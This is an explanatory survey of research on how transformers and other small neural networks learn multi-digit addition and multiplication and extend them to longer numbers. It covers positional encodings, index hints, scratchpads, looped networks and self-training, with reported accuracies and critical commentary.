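To add two numbers, a model has to find the two digits in each column and then add them, along with any carry. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, argue that finding the digits is the harder part. Adding them involves only 200 cases (100 digit pairs, each with or without a carry), and short sums already cover all of them.

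The matching digits are hard to find because the distance between them depends on the length of the numbers. In "347+125", the 7 and the 5 are four places apart, and the matching digits of two n-digit numbers are n + 1 places apart. Suppose a model trained on three-digit numbers has learned to look four places back from each digit of the second number. With six-digit numbers, the correct distance is seven. Looking four places back from the first digit of the second number, the model finds the fourth digit of the first number, and from the fourth digit it finds the plus sign.

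The distances are even longer when the model writes the answer. If all the numbers in an n-digit sum run from the units upwards, the model has to look n places back for one digit and 2n + 1 places back for the other. In training on up to ten digits, it never has to look back more than 21 places, but an 11-digit sum requires 23 for every column. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained on ten digits and tested on 11 often made errors by adding a neighbour of the correct digit instead. Writing each pair of matching digits side by side didn't help, because the errors moved to neighbouring positions in the answer.

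A transformer gets the order of its tokens from a signal called a positional encoding. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single attention layer without this signal can't distinguish two prompts that contain the same tokens in a different order, as long as the last token is the same. It must therefore begin its answers to 12+34 and 43+21 with the same digit. Such a model can reach at most 6.2% accuracy on three-digit sums and 0.13% on five-digit ones. Deeper models can work out some of the order without a positional encoding, because each token can attend only to earlier ones.

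The simplest positional encoding is a learned vector for each position in the text. A sum of two n-digit numbers with an answer of n + 1 digits takes 3n + 3 tokens, which is 63 for 20 digits and 303 for 100. After training on 20 digits, the vectors for positions 64 to 303 still have their random starting values. T5 instead adjusts the attention scores according to the distance between two tokens, but it groups long distances into wide bins and applies the same adjustment to every distance in a bin.

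When digits are written in the usual order, carries can make the first digit of the answer depend on the last digits of the numbers. For example, 4,444 + 5,555 is 9,999, but 4,445 + 5,555 is 10,000. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless found that errors were about equally common in sums with and without carries, and concluded that carries are not the main obstacle to adding longer numbers.

That conclusion holds for random numbers, where carries seldom travel far. A column passes on an incoming carry only when its digits add to exactly 9, which 10 of the 100 digit pairs do. Fewer than one in a hundred random 100-digit sums contain four such columns in a row, so tests on random sums are weak evidence of how models handle long chains of carries.

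### Reversed digits and index hints

If the model writes the answer from the units upwards, so that the answer to 653 + 49 is "207" instead of "702", it can work out the carry into the next column from only the two digits of the current column and the answer digit it has just written. If the two digits add up to 10 or more, there is a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, there is none. If they add up to 9, there is a carry exactly when the answer digit is 0. The designer supplies this order, which is the one people use to add by hand.

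Reversing the digit order alone extends the range very little. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) lists early results in which models with learned position vectors did not extend beyond seven digits, and models with no positional encoding extended from eight digits to nine. T5 did worse with reversed digits than with the usual order, and the 220-million-parameter model's score on the 60-digit test fell from 86.2% to zero.

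Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, attributed models' failure on longer numbers to a reliance on position signals that happen to work for short ones. One of their remedies was to put random spaces between the digits so that models could not rely on absolute positions. With only 120,000 examples, their models extrapolated from 10 digits to 12, while ordinary training gave no extrapolation.

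Index hints, which a separate group led by Hattie Zhou introduced in 2023, go much further. They put a letter before each digit to mark its column, so 576 + 361 = 937 becomes

a6b7c5 + a1b6c3 = a7b3c9.

After writing "b", the model finds the earlier "b"s, however far back they are, and reads the digit after each one. Transformers learn this kind of lookup easily. With hints and no positional encoding, models trained on 30 digits extrapolated to 45. The designer uses the hints to mark which digits share a column, but they double the length of the text, and the model also has to write the letters correctly.

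### FIRE and the effect of the random seed

Zhou and colleagues combined reversed digits and index hints with two changes to the positions. The first was FIRE, an encoding that adds to the attention score between positions i and j the term

f(ψ(i − j) / ψ(max(L, i))), with ψ(x) = ln(cx + 1),

where f is a small learned network, and L and c are learned numbers. The ratio always lies between 0 and 1, so f never receives an input outside that interval, however long the text is. But precision suffers. With c = 1 and i = 200, distances of 100 and 101 give 0.870 and 0.872, which are hard to tell apart. The second change, randomised positions, numbers the training tokens with increasing but irregular position numbers from a range longer than any test, so that large numbers are familiar.

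The model had 25 million weights and trained on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits. The best of ten runs got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. Without index hints, none of the position encodings worked on sums longer than those in training, and FIRE did poorly even on 40-digit sums, probably because its blurred distances can't pick out a single digit. With digits in the usual order, FIRE's accuracy fell beyond 60 digits. Randomised positions helped FIRE a great deal but harmed another distance-based encoding, so a fix that works with one encoding can fail with another.

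The length of the training sums mattered more than the size of the model. Models trained on up to 10 digits didn't extrapolate at all, while training on 20 digits was enough to add 25-digit numbers, and training on 30 digits was enough for 45. After training on 40 digits, a model with 5 million weights reached 80% accuracy on 100-digit sums, higher than a model with 268 million weights.

The results also depended heavily on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Ten FIRE runs with the same data order and different starting weights all fitted the training sums almost perfectly, but some were near perfect on 100-digit sums while others were at zero by 90 digits. Changing only the order of the examples also produced large differences. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the spread only slightly. Accuracy was also unstable in the T5 experiments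 of 2021, shifting by 20 to 40 percentage points when only the seed for the training data changed.

The best result from ten runs shows what a design can do but gives little idea of how a typical run will perform. If each run had a 30% chance of learning a rule that extrapolates, the best of ten would succeed 97% of the time.

### Numbering digits by their place

Index hints put the column labels in the text, but they can also go into the positional encoding. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, restart the count at the beginning of every number, which they call Abacus embeddings. With all numbers reversed, 347 + 125 = 472 looks like this:

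| Token | 7 | 4 | 3 | + | 5 | 2 | 1 | = | 2 | 7 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Abacus position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Abacus embeddings give digits from the same column the same position number, whatever the length of the sum. Each position has a learned vector, so training only on short numbers would leave the vectors for high positions untrained. To prevent this, McLeish and colleagues start the count at a random value from 1 to 100 during training and always at 1 during testing. A 20-digit number that starts at 100 reaches position 119, so even short numbers can train all the vectors that a 100-digit sum needs.

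They trained 16-layer models on 20 million sums of up to 20 digits, using one graphics card for a day. The models then got 92.9% of longer sums right, averaged over all combinations of lengths up to 100 digits. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when the model also received its input again at every layer and went through its layers twice. *Position as Probability* (Lee, 2025), which compares such methods and introduces a new one, reports 97.9% for 100-digit sums.

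The random start also sets the maximum length. Models with starting values up to 101 had trained vectors for positions up to 120, and they added 120-digit numbers with at least 95% accuracy. With starting values up to 175 and training sums of 40 digits, the last position trained was 214, and the models had trouble with the highest positions because these rarely appeared in training.

Abacus embeddings encode each digit's position within its number, which helps models sort longer numbers but not longer lists. McLeish and colleagues also trained models to sort lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, Abacus models sorted 68.6% of the lists correctly, compared with 55.3% for FIRE. When the lists grew to 30 numbers instead, Abacus models sorted only 9.7% correctly, compared with 21.4% for FIRE.

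Position coupling, which Cho and colleagues developed at about the same time, also gives digits in the same column the same position number. It keeps the two numbers in the usual order, reverses only the answer and fills shorter numbers with zeros. Single-layer models trained on 10 digits reached 70, those trained on 20 reached 135, and those trained on 30 reached 200, the longest that the position table allowed. Reaching a length meant a median accuracy above 95% over eight runs, so at least five of the runs at 200 digits were above 90%, but the other three could have failed. In the same experiments, models with index hints trained on 30 digits got no further than 50 and failed completely at 70 and above.

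| Method | Digits in training | Digits in testing | Accuracy | Runs | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints with FIRE and randomised positions | up to 40 | 100 | over 98% | best of 10 | column labels in the text |
| Abacus, standard transformer | up to 20 | longer, up to 100 | 92.9% | mean of 3 | each digit's place in its number |
| Abacus, looped layers | up to 20 | longer, up to 100 | 99.1% | mean of 3 | the same, plus repeated computation |
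| Position coupling | up to 30 | 200 | above 95% | median of 8 | which digits share a column |

With coupled positions, even a tiny transformer has enough capacity for very long sums. Cho and colleagues construct one with a single layer, two attention heads and no normalisation that adds numbers of up to

2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2

digits, where d is the length of its vectors and the brackets mean rounding down. For d = 64 that is about 8.4 million digits. A model they trained on sums of up to five digits had arrived at much the same method. One head attended to the two digits to add, and the other attended to the three tokens that determine the carry.

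In this set-up, accuracy on long sums was similar for models with one to five layers and slightly lower for six, although a six-layer model can represent everything that a one-layer model can. Cho and colleagues suspect that a bigger model is more likely to find a shortcut that works only for the training lengths. But six layers did better than one when the numbers were neither reversed nor padded with zeros, a format that requires a more complicated rule.

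Sums of many numbers are harder because the model also has to keep track of which number it is adding. The models in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019) handled larger numbers but not more of them. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) extends position coupling to this case by using two levels of positions and having the model write out intermediate sums. These models extrapolate to both longer numbers and more of them. Models that wrote out the same steps but used FIRE or no positional encoding failed completely on sums of 13 numbers with 13 digits each.

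In all these methods, somebody tells the model which digits belong together. Lee's own method, PRISM, tries to learn this from the text. At each token the model keeps a probability for every possible position number and then updates these probabilities. Apart from a final sharpening step and a chance of returning to zero, the new probability of position k is

(stay) · h(k) + (up) · h(k − 1) + (down) · h(k + 1),

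where h holds the old probabilities and the model chooses the weights "stay", "up" and "down" from the text. A model that moved up at every digit and returned to zero at each plus sign would reproduce the Abacus numbering. PRISM models extrapolated from 10 digits to over 30 in both addition and multiplication without index hints. But they learned from worked solutions that were more than four times as long as the bare answers, so the designer still supplied the method of calculation.

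### How a small model fails, step by step

A single accuracy figure can combine several different errors. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) separates them in very small transformers with one or two layers. The models were trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written in the usual digit order with leading zeros, such as 49+07=056. These sums include all 200 cases of adding two digits with or without a carry, so failures on three-digit sums can't be due to a case missing from the training data.

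The model first failed on numbers that were no larger. It got 92.0% of the two-digit sums right, but only 0.08% when the same sums were written with an extra leading zero in each number, as in 049+007=0056. Shintani then fixed the errors one after another by adding training examples aimed at each, and compared most of these fixes with adding the same number of other examples.

| Error | Added training examples | Test | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with them |
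|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer layout confuses the model | two-digit sums with an extra zero | the same sums with an extra zero | 0.08% | 44.3% |
| Hundreds digit treated as a carry | examples aimed at the carry | three-digit sums, no carry into the hundreds | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Lower digits don't fit the upper ones | lower digits together with correct upper digits | three-digit sums, no carry into the hundreds | 31.0% | 54.1% |
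| Tens digit slightly off | examples aimed at the tens digit | three-digit sums above 999 | 66.4% | 82.2% |

The second error comes from the training data, because in the sum of two two-digit numbers the hundreds digit is just the carry from the tens, so it is always 0 or 1. For 241 + 320, the model therefore strongly favored 0 over 5 as the hundreds digit. The added examples reversed this and raised the share of answers with the first two digits right from almost nothing to 69%. The other two digits were right in only 5% of those cases, which the next repair addressed. After that repair, when a larger two-layer model got the first two digits right but the answer wrong, the tens digit was the only mistake 95 to 97% of the time. It tended to be too low when no carry went into the hundreds and too high when one did.

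The study shows that fixing one error can expose another, but it is weak evidence about extrapolation. Each repair adds examples of the failing kind, so the later tests are closer to the training data than the first. In the first row, the added examples included the test sums, and the model still got fewer than half of those sums right. Its accuracy on ordinary two-digit sums also fell, from 92.0% to 58.9%. This suggests that the one-layer model was too small.

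Shintani also tried position schemes modelled on Abacus embeddings and position coupling, but neither solved the layout problem. These versions were simplified and kept the answer in the usual order. The result is therefore compatible with that of Cho and colleagues, who found that one-layer models need zero-padded numbers and a reversed answer to extrapolate almost perfectly.

### Multiplication

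Multiplying long numbers is harder than adding them because a column of the answer can combine many products of two digits. For two 15-digit numbers, the middle column adds 15 such products, which can total 15 × 81 = 1,215 before any carries. For two 30-digit numbers, it can reach 2,430. A model that adds up a whole column at once therefore has to handle totals outside its training range for longer numbers, even though the digits are still 0 to 9.

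Some of the best-known results on multiplication come from tests on numbers no longer than those in training. Shen and colleagues' model was essentially perfect up to 12 digits and still good at 15, whereas ordinarily trained models fail at four. McLeish and colleagues' Abacus models were nearly perfect up to 15 digits, the longest length in training.

Multiplication is easier to extrapolate if one factor stays short. Cho and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by two-digit numbers, so that each column has at most two products to add. Models with at least two layers extrapolated to longer first numbers, while a one-layer model couldn't learn even the training examples. They also constructed a two-layer transformer with ten attention heads that can do this for enormously long numbers. The later work on longer and more numerous summands handles the case where both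 factors grow, using three levels of positions and written intermediate steps.

*Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) trained models on five-digit numbers. Models in which every token can attend to every other could then add longer numbers if their positional encoding depended on relative distance. Multiplying numbers of up to 35 digits by three-digit numbers, however, required a few long examples in the training set, so it was not extrapolation in the strict sense.

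### Rules that see only their neighbours

Two papers from 2026 abandon the transformer for this kind of task. In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, Zichao Wei (2026) proposes three conditions that a network must meet to work at any length. Locality means that each cell of a row or grid changes only according to its neighbours. Symmetry means that the same rule applies everywhere and at every step. Stability means that the values return to discrete symbols after every step, so small errors can't build up. A network that meets all three conditions is a cellular automaton whose rule is learned in training.

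Such a network with 99 weights trained on 16-bit binary sums for 24 seconds. It then got every test sum right, at lengths up to a million bits. The number of steps depends on how far the carries travel. Random million-bit numbers took 22 steps, while 111…1 + 1, where the carry travels the whole way, took 1,000,001.

The training explains much of this success. The network learned to predict the next step of a procedure that a person had already written down, starting from randomly chosen intermediate states, so it didn't have to discover how to add from finished sums. Since the learned rule depends on only a few neighbouring cells, 16-bit examples can cover every combination of cells it will be applied to, and a million-bit sum then requires only interpolation at each cell.

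Wei also holds that any accuracy below 100% proves that a model hasn't learned the rule at all. This seems too strong. A model that gets 98% of 100-digit sums right gets only about one digit in 5,000 wrong, and Zhou and colleagues found that most of the wrong 100-digit answers from their FIRE models had a single wrong digit. Such occasional errors look more like noise than a wrong rule, although they would still spoil most answers of 10,000 digits. Wei's claim that transformer methods such as position coupling stop at two or three times the training length is out of date, since position coupling had already reached nearly seven times.

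Zichao Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that multiplication requires information from distant digits only because of the way we write it. To multiply two n-bit numbers, Wei fills a grid in which the cell in row i and column j holds the product of bit i of the first number and bit j of the second. At each step, every value outside the first column moves one row down and one column towards the first. In the first column, each cell keeps its remainder after division by 2, passes the carry to the next row, and adds the value that arrives from the second column.

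For 3 × 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary, the first column starts as 1, 1, 0, 0, with the units first. It then becomes 1, 2, 1, 0, then 1, 0, 2, 0, and finally 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 9 in binary.

In this layout no cell holds a value above 3, because each cell receives at most one remainder, one carry and one new product per step. This avoids the column totals that grow with length in ordinary multiplication. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, a network with 321 weights multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits (about 1,200 decimal digits) without an error on 50 random pairs at each of the longer lengths. It succeeded with all ten random seeds, and a version with 161 weights succeeded with nine out of ten.

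Five other networks, including three small transformers, received the same grid and the same training, and all failed on longer numbers. Wei reports that each had learned the single step perfectly and failed only when repeating it, and blames attention weights that change with the size of the grid. But one of the five can't have learned the step perfectly, because it processes each cell without access to its neighbours and so has no information about which value is about to arrive. None of the transformers was restricted to neighbouring cells, so the comparison also doesn't separate the effect of attention from the effect of access to the whole grid.

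The experiment supports the claim that the difficulty depends on the layout and the network together. Whether the distant dependence is a "mirage" depends partly on how long-range dependence is defined. The top bit of a product still depends on all the bits of both numbers, but the information now travels one cell at a time over roughly n steps. Wei doesn't count this as long-range dependence, because no single step connects distant cells.

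The grid also already contains every product of two bits, so the network doesn't have to compute them. As in the addition experiment, the training examples were single steps of the correct procedure. The experiments cover only binary numbers, and decimal digits would need a more elaborate encoding. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the number of cell updates grows with the cube of the length. Multiplying two 4,096-bit numbers takes about 140 billion updates.

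## Computing step by step

Wei's grid network multiplied numbers 683 times as long as those it was trained on because it repeated one small step as often as the numbers required. A standard transformer can't do this because it has a fixed number of layers, and every problem, short or long, goes through each layer once before the first token of the answer appears.

### Why a fixed number of layers runs out

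Long addition is a loop over columns. In each column the procedure adds the digits a and b to the carry c from the column on the right, and computes

s = a + b + c, digit = s mod 10, new carry = 1 if s is at least 10, otherwise 0.

For 2,748 + 6,557 the loop runs four times.

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8, 7 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
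| Tens | 4, 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 7, 5 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Thousands | 2, 6 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Addition applies the same rule in every column, and only the carry links one column to the next, so a 100-digit sum applies the rule from four-digit sums 100 times. A model that writes the leading digit first may need to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes anything. If each layer handles one column, a 12-layer transformer can follow a chain of at most 12 columns.

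Addition does have a shortcut. A block of neighbouring columns either always produces a carry, never produces one, or passes on the carry it receives. The behaviour of two adjacent blocks determines how they behave together, so one layer can join single columns into pairs, the next can join pairs into fours, and L layers can cover 2ᴸ columns, which is 128 for seven layers and 1,024 for ten. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) use a tree of this kind to construct transformers for any yes-or-no task that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one reading of its input. They also point out that transformers are hard to train on such tasks, so training may not find the shortcut. Even with the shortcut, a fixed number of layers can only handle inputs up to some length, and many procedures have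 no known shortcut.

A network can compute more steps by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, which adds a pass through all the layers for every token written, or by running the same layers several times before it answers. Both methods remove the fixed limit on the number of steps, but errors then accumulate. If each step goes wrong independently with probability ε, all n steps succeed with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000, that probability is 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000.

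### Scratchpads

Nye and colleagues introduced the scratchpad in 2021. They trained a model on examples that contained the intermediate steps of a calculation as well as the answer, and the model learned to write such steps before its own answer. For the sum above, the steps might be "8 + 7 = 15, write 5, carry 1", then "4 + 5 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 1", and so on. Each line needs only two digits and the carry from the line before, so the text stores what the loop would keep in memory. The reasoning traces that today's language models write before they answer work the same way, in a freer format.

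A scratchpad only helps if every line is small enough for one pass through the network. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model that multiplies by splitting both numbers into hundreds, tens and units. For 983 × 43 it has to write

36,000 + 2,700 + 3,200 + 240 + 120 + 9

and then the total, 42,269. The model got the single products and their zeros right, and it could add two numbers almost perfectly. Yet it scored 0.0% on complete multiplications, because the format asked for the total of up to nine terms in one go. The paper attributes the failure to the model's depth. A format with running totals (38,700, then 41,900, then 42,140 and so on) would turn that line into a series of two-number additions, which the model could already do.

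With well-chosen steps, transformers have reached about twice their training length in multiplication, according to earlier results collected in *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026). In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, the scratchpad records every move of a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. Models trained on numbers of up to 50 digits times one- or three-digit numbers got 97% of the products right when the long factor had 100 digits. When both factors grow, the best result comes from *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*. Its models, trained on products of up to 10 by 10 digits, had a median accuracy of at least 78.55% on products of up to 20 by 15 digits. An answer counted as correct only if every written step was correct.

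### Networks that repeat their layers

The Neural GPU, which Kaiser and Sutskever introduced in 2015, was an early network that took more steps on longer inputs. It keeps the problem on a grid of cells and updates every cell from its neighbours, using the same weights at every step. Unlike Wei's networks, it learned only from problems and their answers, plus a bound on the number of steps. After training on about 200,000 binary sums or products of up to 20 bits, a network with 10,368 weights made no errors on random problems of 2,000 bits.

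Price, Zaremba and Sutskever reported in 2016 that the Neural GPU's success depended heavily on the random seed. They also found that it failed on long carries, which random numbers seldom contain, and on symmetric inputs, such as numbers made of one repeated digit. Papazov and colleagues reported that on such numbers it was reliable only at 20 bits or fewer for addition and 8 or fewer for multiplication. Training also required special techniques, including gradually increasing the difficulty and adding random noise to the gradients.

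Looped transformers apply the same idea to transformer layers. The looped models of McLeish and colleagues went through their layers twice, whatever the length of the sum. Fan and colleagues, in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), instead let the number of loops grow with the length of the problem. One of their tasks was parity, deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A loop can solve it by reading one symbol per round and flipping a bit whenever that symbol is a one, so a string of n symbols needs n rounds. In training, Fan and colleagues ran the same layers for n rounds and gave the model the original input again at each round. They trained it only on the final answer, without showing it the intermediate states. After training on strings of up to 20 symbols, the model was still nearly perfect on strings of about 50.

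This design requires knowing how many rounds a problem of each length takes. If a network always runs ten rounds in training, nothing pushes it toward a rule that handles one symbol per round. At test time, stopping too early leaves the answer unfinished, and running too long can spoil a finished answer unless the learned step leaves it unchanged. Fan and colleagues either supplied the correct number of rounds at test time or ran the model for many rounds and took the output with the highest confidence. The second option doesn't require knowing the number for new problems, but it relies on the model assigning higher confidence to finished answers than to unfinished ones.

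### Training on the model's own answers

A model can also work up to long problems gradually. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a group led by Nayoung Lee trained a standard transformer on short problems, had it answer slightly longer ones, added its answers to the training data, and repeated the process with increasingly long problems. The model progressed from adding 10-digit numbers to adding 100-digit numbers without changes to its architecture or positional encoding and without being given correct answers to the longer sums.

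This works because models often stay accurate one or two digits beyond their training range, even if they fail at twice the length. Each round therefore requires only a small extrapolation, and the new answers, most of which are correct, extend the training range for the next round.

Wrong answers can enter the training data. Going from 10 to 100 digits one digit at a time takes 90 rounds. If each round made 1% of the correct answers wrong and later rounds copied the errors, only about 40% would still be right at the end. Lee's group therefore discarded suspiciously short answers, trained several models from different seeds, and kept the answers on which most of them agreed. This filtering made the gains from round to round much larger in some tasks. However, voting doesn't help when all the models make the same mistake. The method also needs someone to decide what counts as slightly harder.

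### Learning a procedure from its visible steps

Papazov and colleagues give a very small network an unlimited grid of squares to use as a scratchpad. The network can move around the grid, which they compare to a blackboard. For each task they wrote a program, the expert, that does schoolbook addition or multiplication on the grid, and they trained the network to imitate it.

A trace of the expert's work lists, for each step, the symbol on the current square, the symbol the expert writes there, and its next move (left, right, up, down or stop). The trace leaves out the expert's internal state, which includes whether there is a carry. The same visible symbol can therefore require different actions at different steps, so the network has to learn what to remember. Wei's networks, by contrast, trained on steps that showed the whole state.

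The network itself has no activation functions. It keeps a vector h, and when it reads symbol x it computes

new h = A[x] · h, scores for writing = B[x] · h, scores for moving = C[x] · h,

where A[x], B[x] and C[x] are matrices of weights, one set for each symbol. The symbol and the move with the highest scores become the next action. The numbers and all intermediate results stay on the grid, so the vector doesn't have to grow with the problem. If h has one entry for each of the expert's internal states, some choice of weights copies the expert exactly.

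Papazov and colleagues tested addition on numbers of up to 5,000 digits and multiplication on numbers of up to 1,000. They made nine runs for each task. A run passed at a given length if it got every action right on ten random pairs of numbers and on every pair made of repeated digits, such as 777…7 + 333…3.

| Task | Training traces | Longest numbers in training | Weights | Limit of the test | Runs that reached it |
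|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 891 | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 8,227 | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 5,280 | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 162,108 | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

Adding two numbers of 5,000 nines each takes the expert 50,070,010 steps, and multiplying two numbers of 1,000 nines each takes 15,012,991. The successful decimal networks matched the expert at every step. An earlier version of the work, *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), reached 2,450 digits in decimal addition and 180 in decimal multiplication before the graphics card ran out of memory.

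The nine runs for each task used the same network and the same traces, so neither the number of weights nor the training data can explain why some succeeded and others failed. The runs differed only in the length of training and in how gradually the learning rate rose at the start. Training for longer didn't reliably help, and a low training error didn't guarantee success. All nine networks for binary addition handled random 5,000-digit numbers, but four of them failed on repeated digits. Papazov and colleagues repeated the successful recipe with three different sets of training examples, so the results don't depend on one particular set. A variant of the network that works with probabilities reached the limits on binary tasks but couldn't fit even small training sets on decimal ones.

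The traces don't determine the procedure either. Papazov and colleagues constructed a "spurious" program for binary addition that behaves like the expert, except that it counts the digits of the first number as it reads them and stops at the fourth. On 1111 + 1 it halts after four steps and leaves the sum unchanged, while the expert produces 10000. The two programs have identical traces on all 196 possible additions of binary strings with one to three digits. A similar program for multiplication stops at the sixth digit. No amount of training data within the training lengths could rule these programs out.

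Even so, training by gradient descent usually didn't produce the spurious programs. In the variant with probabilities, the larger networks could represent them, yet five out of six runs on each task, binary addition and binary multiplication, reached the limit of the test. One possible reason is a preference for simple procedures, since the spurious programs need 14 and 38 internal states, compared with 11 and 32 for the experts. Papazov and colleagues caution that the number of states may not be the right measure of simplicity, and they leave the source of the preference open. They also don't claim that the failed runs had learned anything like the spurious programs.

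Tests up to a finite length can't show that a network is right on all inputs. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute, for every pair of programs of this kind, a length such that agreement up to that length guarantees agreement on all inputs. They therefore extracted small programs from some of the trained networks and proved that these programs agree with the experts on numbers of any length. The AI model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the researchers checked them. The guarantee applies to the networks themselves only under further assumptions about their internal vectors, which held in every test.

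The result is the longest extrapolation in this area for multiplication of two decimal numbers, but the network gets a lot of help, because a person had already worked out the procedure and the traces show it being carried out square by square. The procedure is also slow, and a 5,000-digit sum takes about 10,000 steps per column. An older method, the neural programmer-interpreter, had already reached 5,000-digit addition with a proof in 2017, after training on 200 traces of sums of up to three digits. Its traces gave the network even more help, because they showed which subroutine the program called at each point and when that subroutine ended.

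Papazov and colleagues also applied the recipe to a program that runs other programs. They trained a network with 4,335 weights on 75 traces of five short programs, with inputs of up to five symbols. The network could then run those programs, and five it had never seen, on inputs of 500 symbols. This is a stronger test than arithmetic because the network has to read unfamiliar instructions from the grid and follow them.

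### When reasoning traces do worse than direct answers

Writing out steps can also hurt. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) compared models that write a proof before answering with models that answer directly. They assembled over 23 million statements of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", for models to judge true or false. They fine-tuned existing language models from three families on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested them on statements with longer proofs.

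The models that wrote proofs generally did better, especially the larger ones, on two large and varied families of statements whose proofs were comparatively short. The direct models did better on two narrow families. One of these covers the pigeonhole principle, which states that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons. Formal proofs of such statements can grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. On this family, the direct version of a model with 7 billion weights beat the version that wrote proofs by about 50 percentage points.

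The error counts partly explain this. Models that wrote proofs tended to make fewer wrong judgements, but on long proofs they often never reached an answer. Each answer is also just "true" or "false", so a direct model can succeed on a narrow family of problems by picking up a surface feature that separates true statements from false ones. Writing a proof doesn't rule out such shortcuts, since Tong and colleagues found that a correct final answer sometimes followed an invalid proof.

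To check that the pattern wasn't peculiar to logic, they trained one-layer transformers on a simpler task with B separate chains of D symbols each, such as A → B → C. The model must say whether one symbol leads to another. It trains on pairs up to some distance apart along a chain and is tested on pairs further apart. Without written steps, accuracy on the distant pairs fell in proportion to 1/B². With steps that listed a whole chain, accuracy stayed high, but longer chains were harder to learn. For a model with vectors of length H, the longest chain it could learn grew in proportion to H when it answered directly, but only to √H when it wrote the chain out. Doubling the chain length therefore requires vectors twice as long without steps and four times as long with them.

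Tong and colleagues attribute this to the growing text. The final answer depends on one symbol in a list, and that symbol's share of the attention shrinks as the list gets longer. In the logic experiments, the main problem was that proofs never ended, so the mechanism is probably different even though both tasks show the same reversal. All these models learned to imitate fixed proofs or lists, whereas today's reasoning models develop their own traces through reinforcement learning, which may teach them to stop in time.

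### Long reasoning in short segments

A model can avoid long traces by summarising its progress at intervals, discarding the earlier text and continuing from the summary. Brösamle and Eckstein studied this on Sudoku by training small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure, which fills in a cell, works out the consequences, and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. Each segment contained 512 tokens of search, followed by a summary of the solver's current state.

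With six layers and segments of this size, the model learned the procedure well. A model of the same size that kept its whole trace in view, trained on puzzles with traces of up to 16,384 tokens, failed on many puzzles with much shorter traces. Storing its internal numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 made no difference, but adding two layers solved the problem. This agrees with the paper's theoretical construction, in which the number of layers and the width of the vectors grow with the logarithm of the amount of text the model has to keep in view.

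A larger model with 12 layers, trained only on Sudokus with traces of up to 4,096 tokens, solved 99.96% of 10,000 random test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, which need between 1 and 9 million tokens each, at least 240 times as many as any training puzzle. If a single wrong token ruins a solution, 92% success over 3 million tokens means about one error in 36 million tokens.

The method extrapolates this far because a hard Sudoku needs more search than an easy one but no more memory. The board always has 81 cells, so the summary stays about the same size and each segment looks like those from training. In Brösamle and Eckstein's terms, the length of a segment depends on the space a computation uses, and only the number of segments depends on the time. A summary of a half-finished 1,000-digit sum, by contrast, must contain the digits still to be added and those already written.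 It grows with the numbers, so the model again has to find the right digits in a longer text than it saw in training.

### Large language models

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known negative result on language models and long calculations, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It found that GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right. Dziri, Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on the problem sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, with or without a scratchpad. It still failed on larger problems after they trained it far beyond the point where accuracy stopped rising, spending $50,000 without scratchpads and $40,000 with them.

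The models' wrong answers were often partly right. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits, so a model can learn both without multiplying. Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers match familiar pieces of a calculation instead of applying a general procedure, and that writing one token at a time might be a basic obstacle. Their experiments support the first conclusion for the models and training they tried, but later scratchpad results, especially those from the Sudoku models, are evidence against the second.

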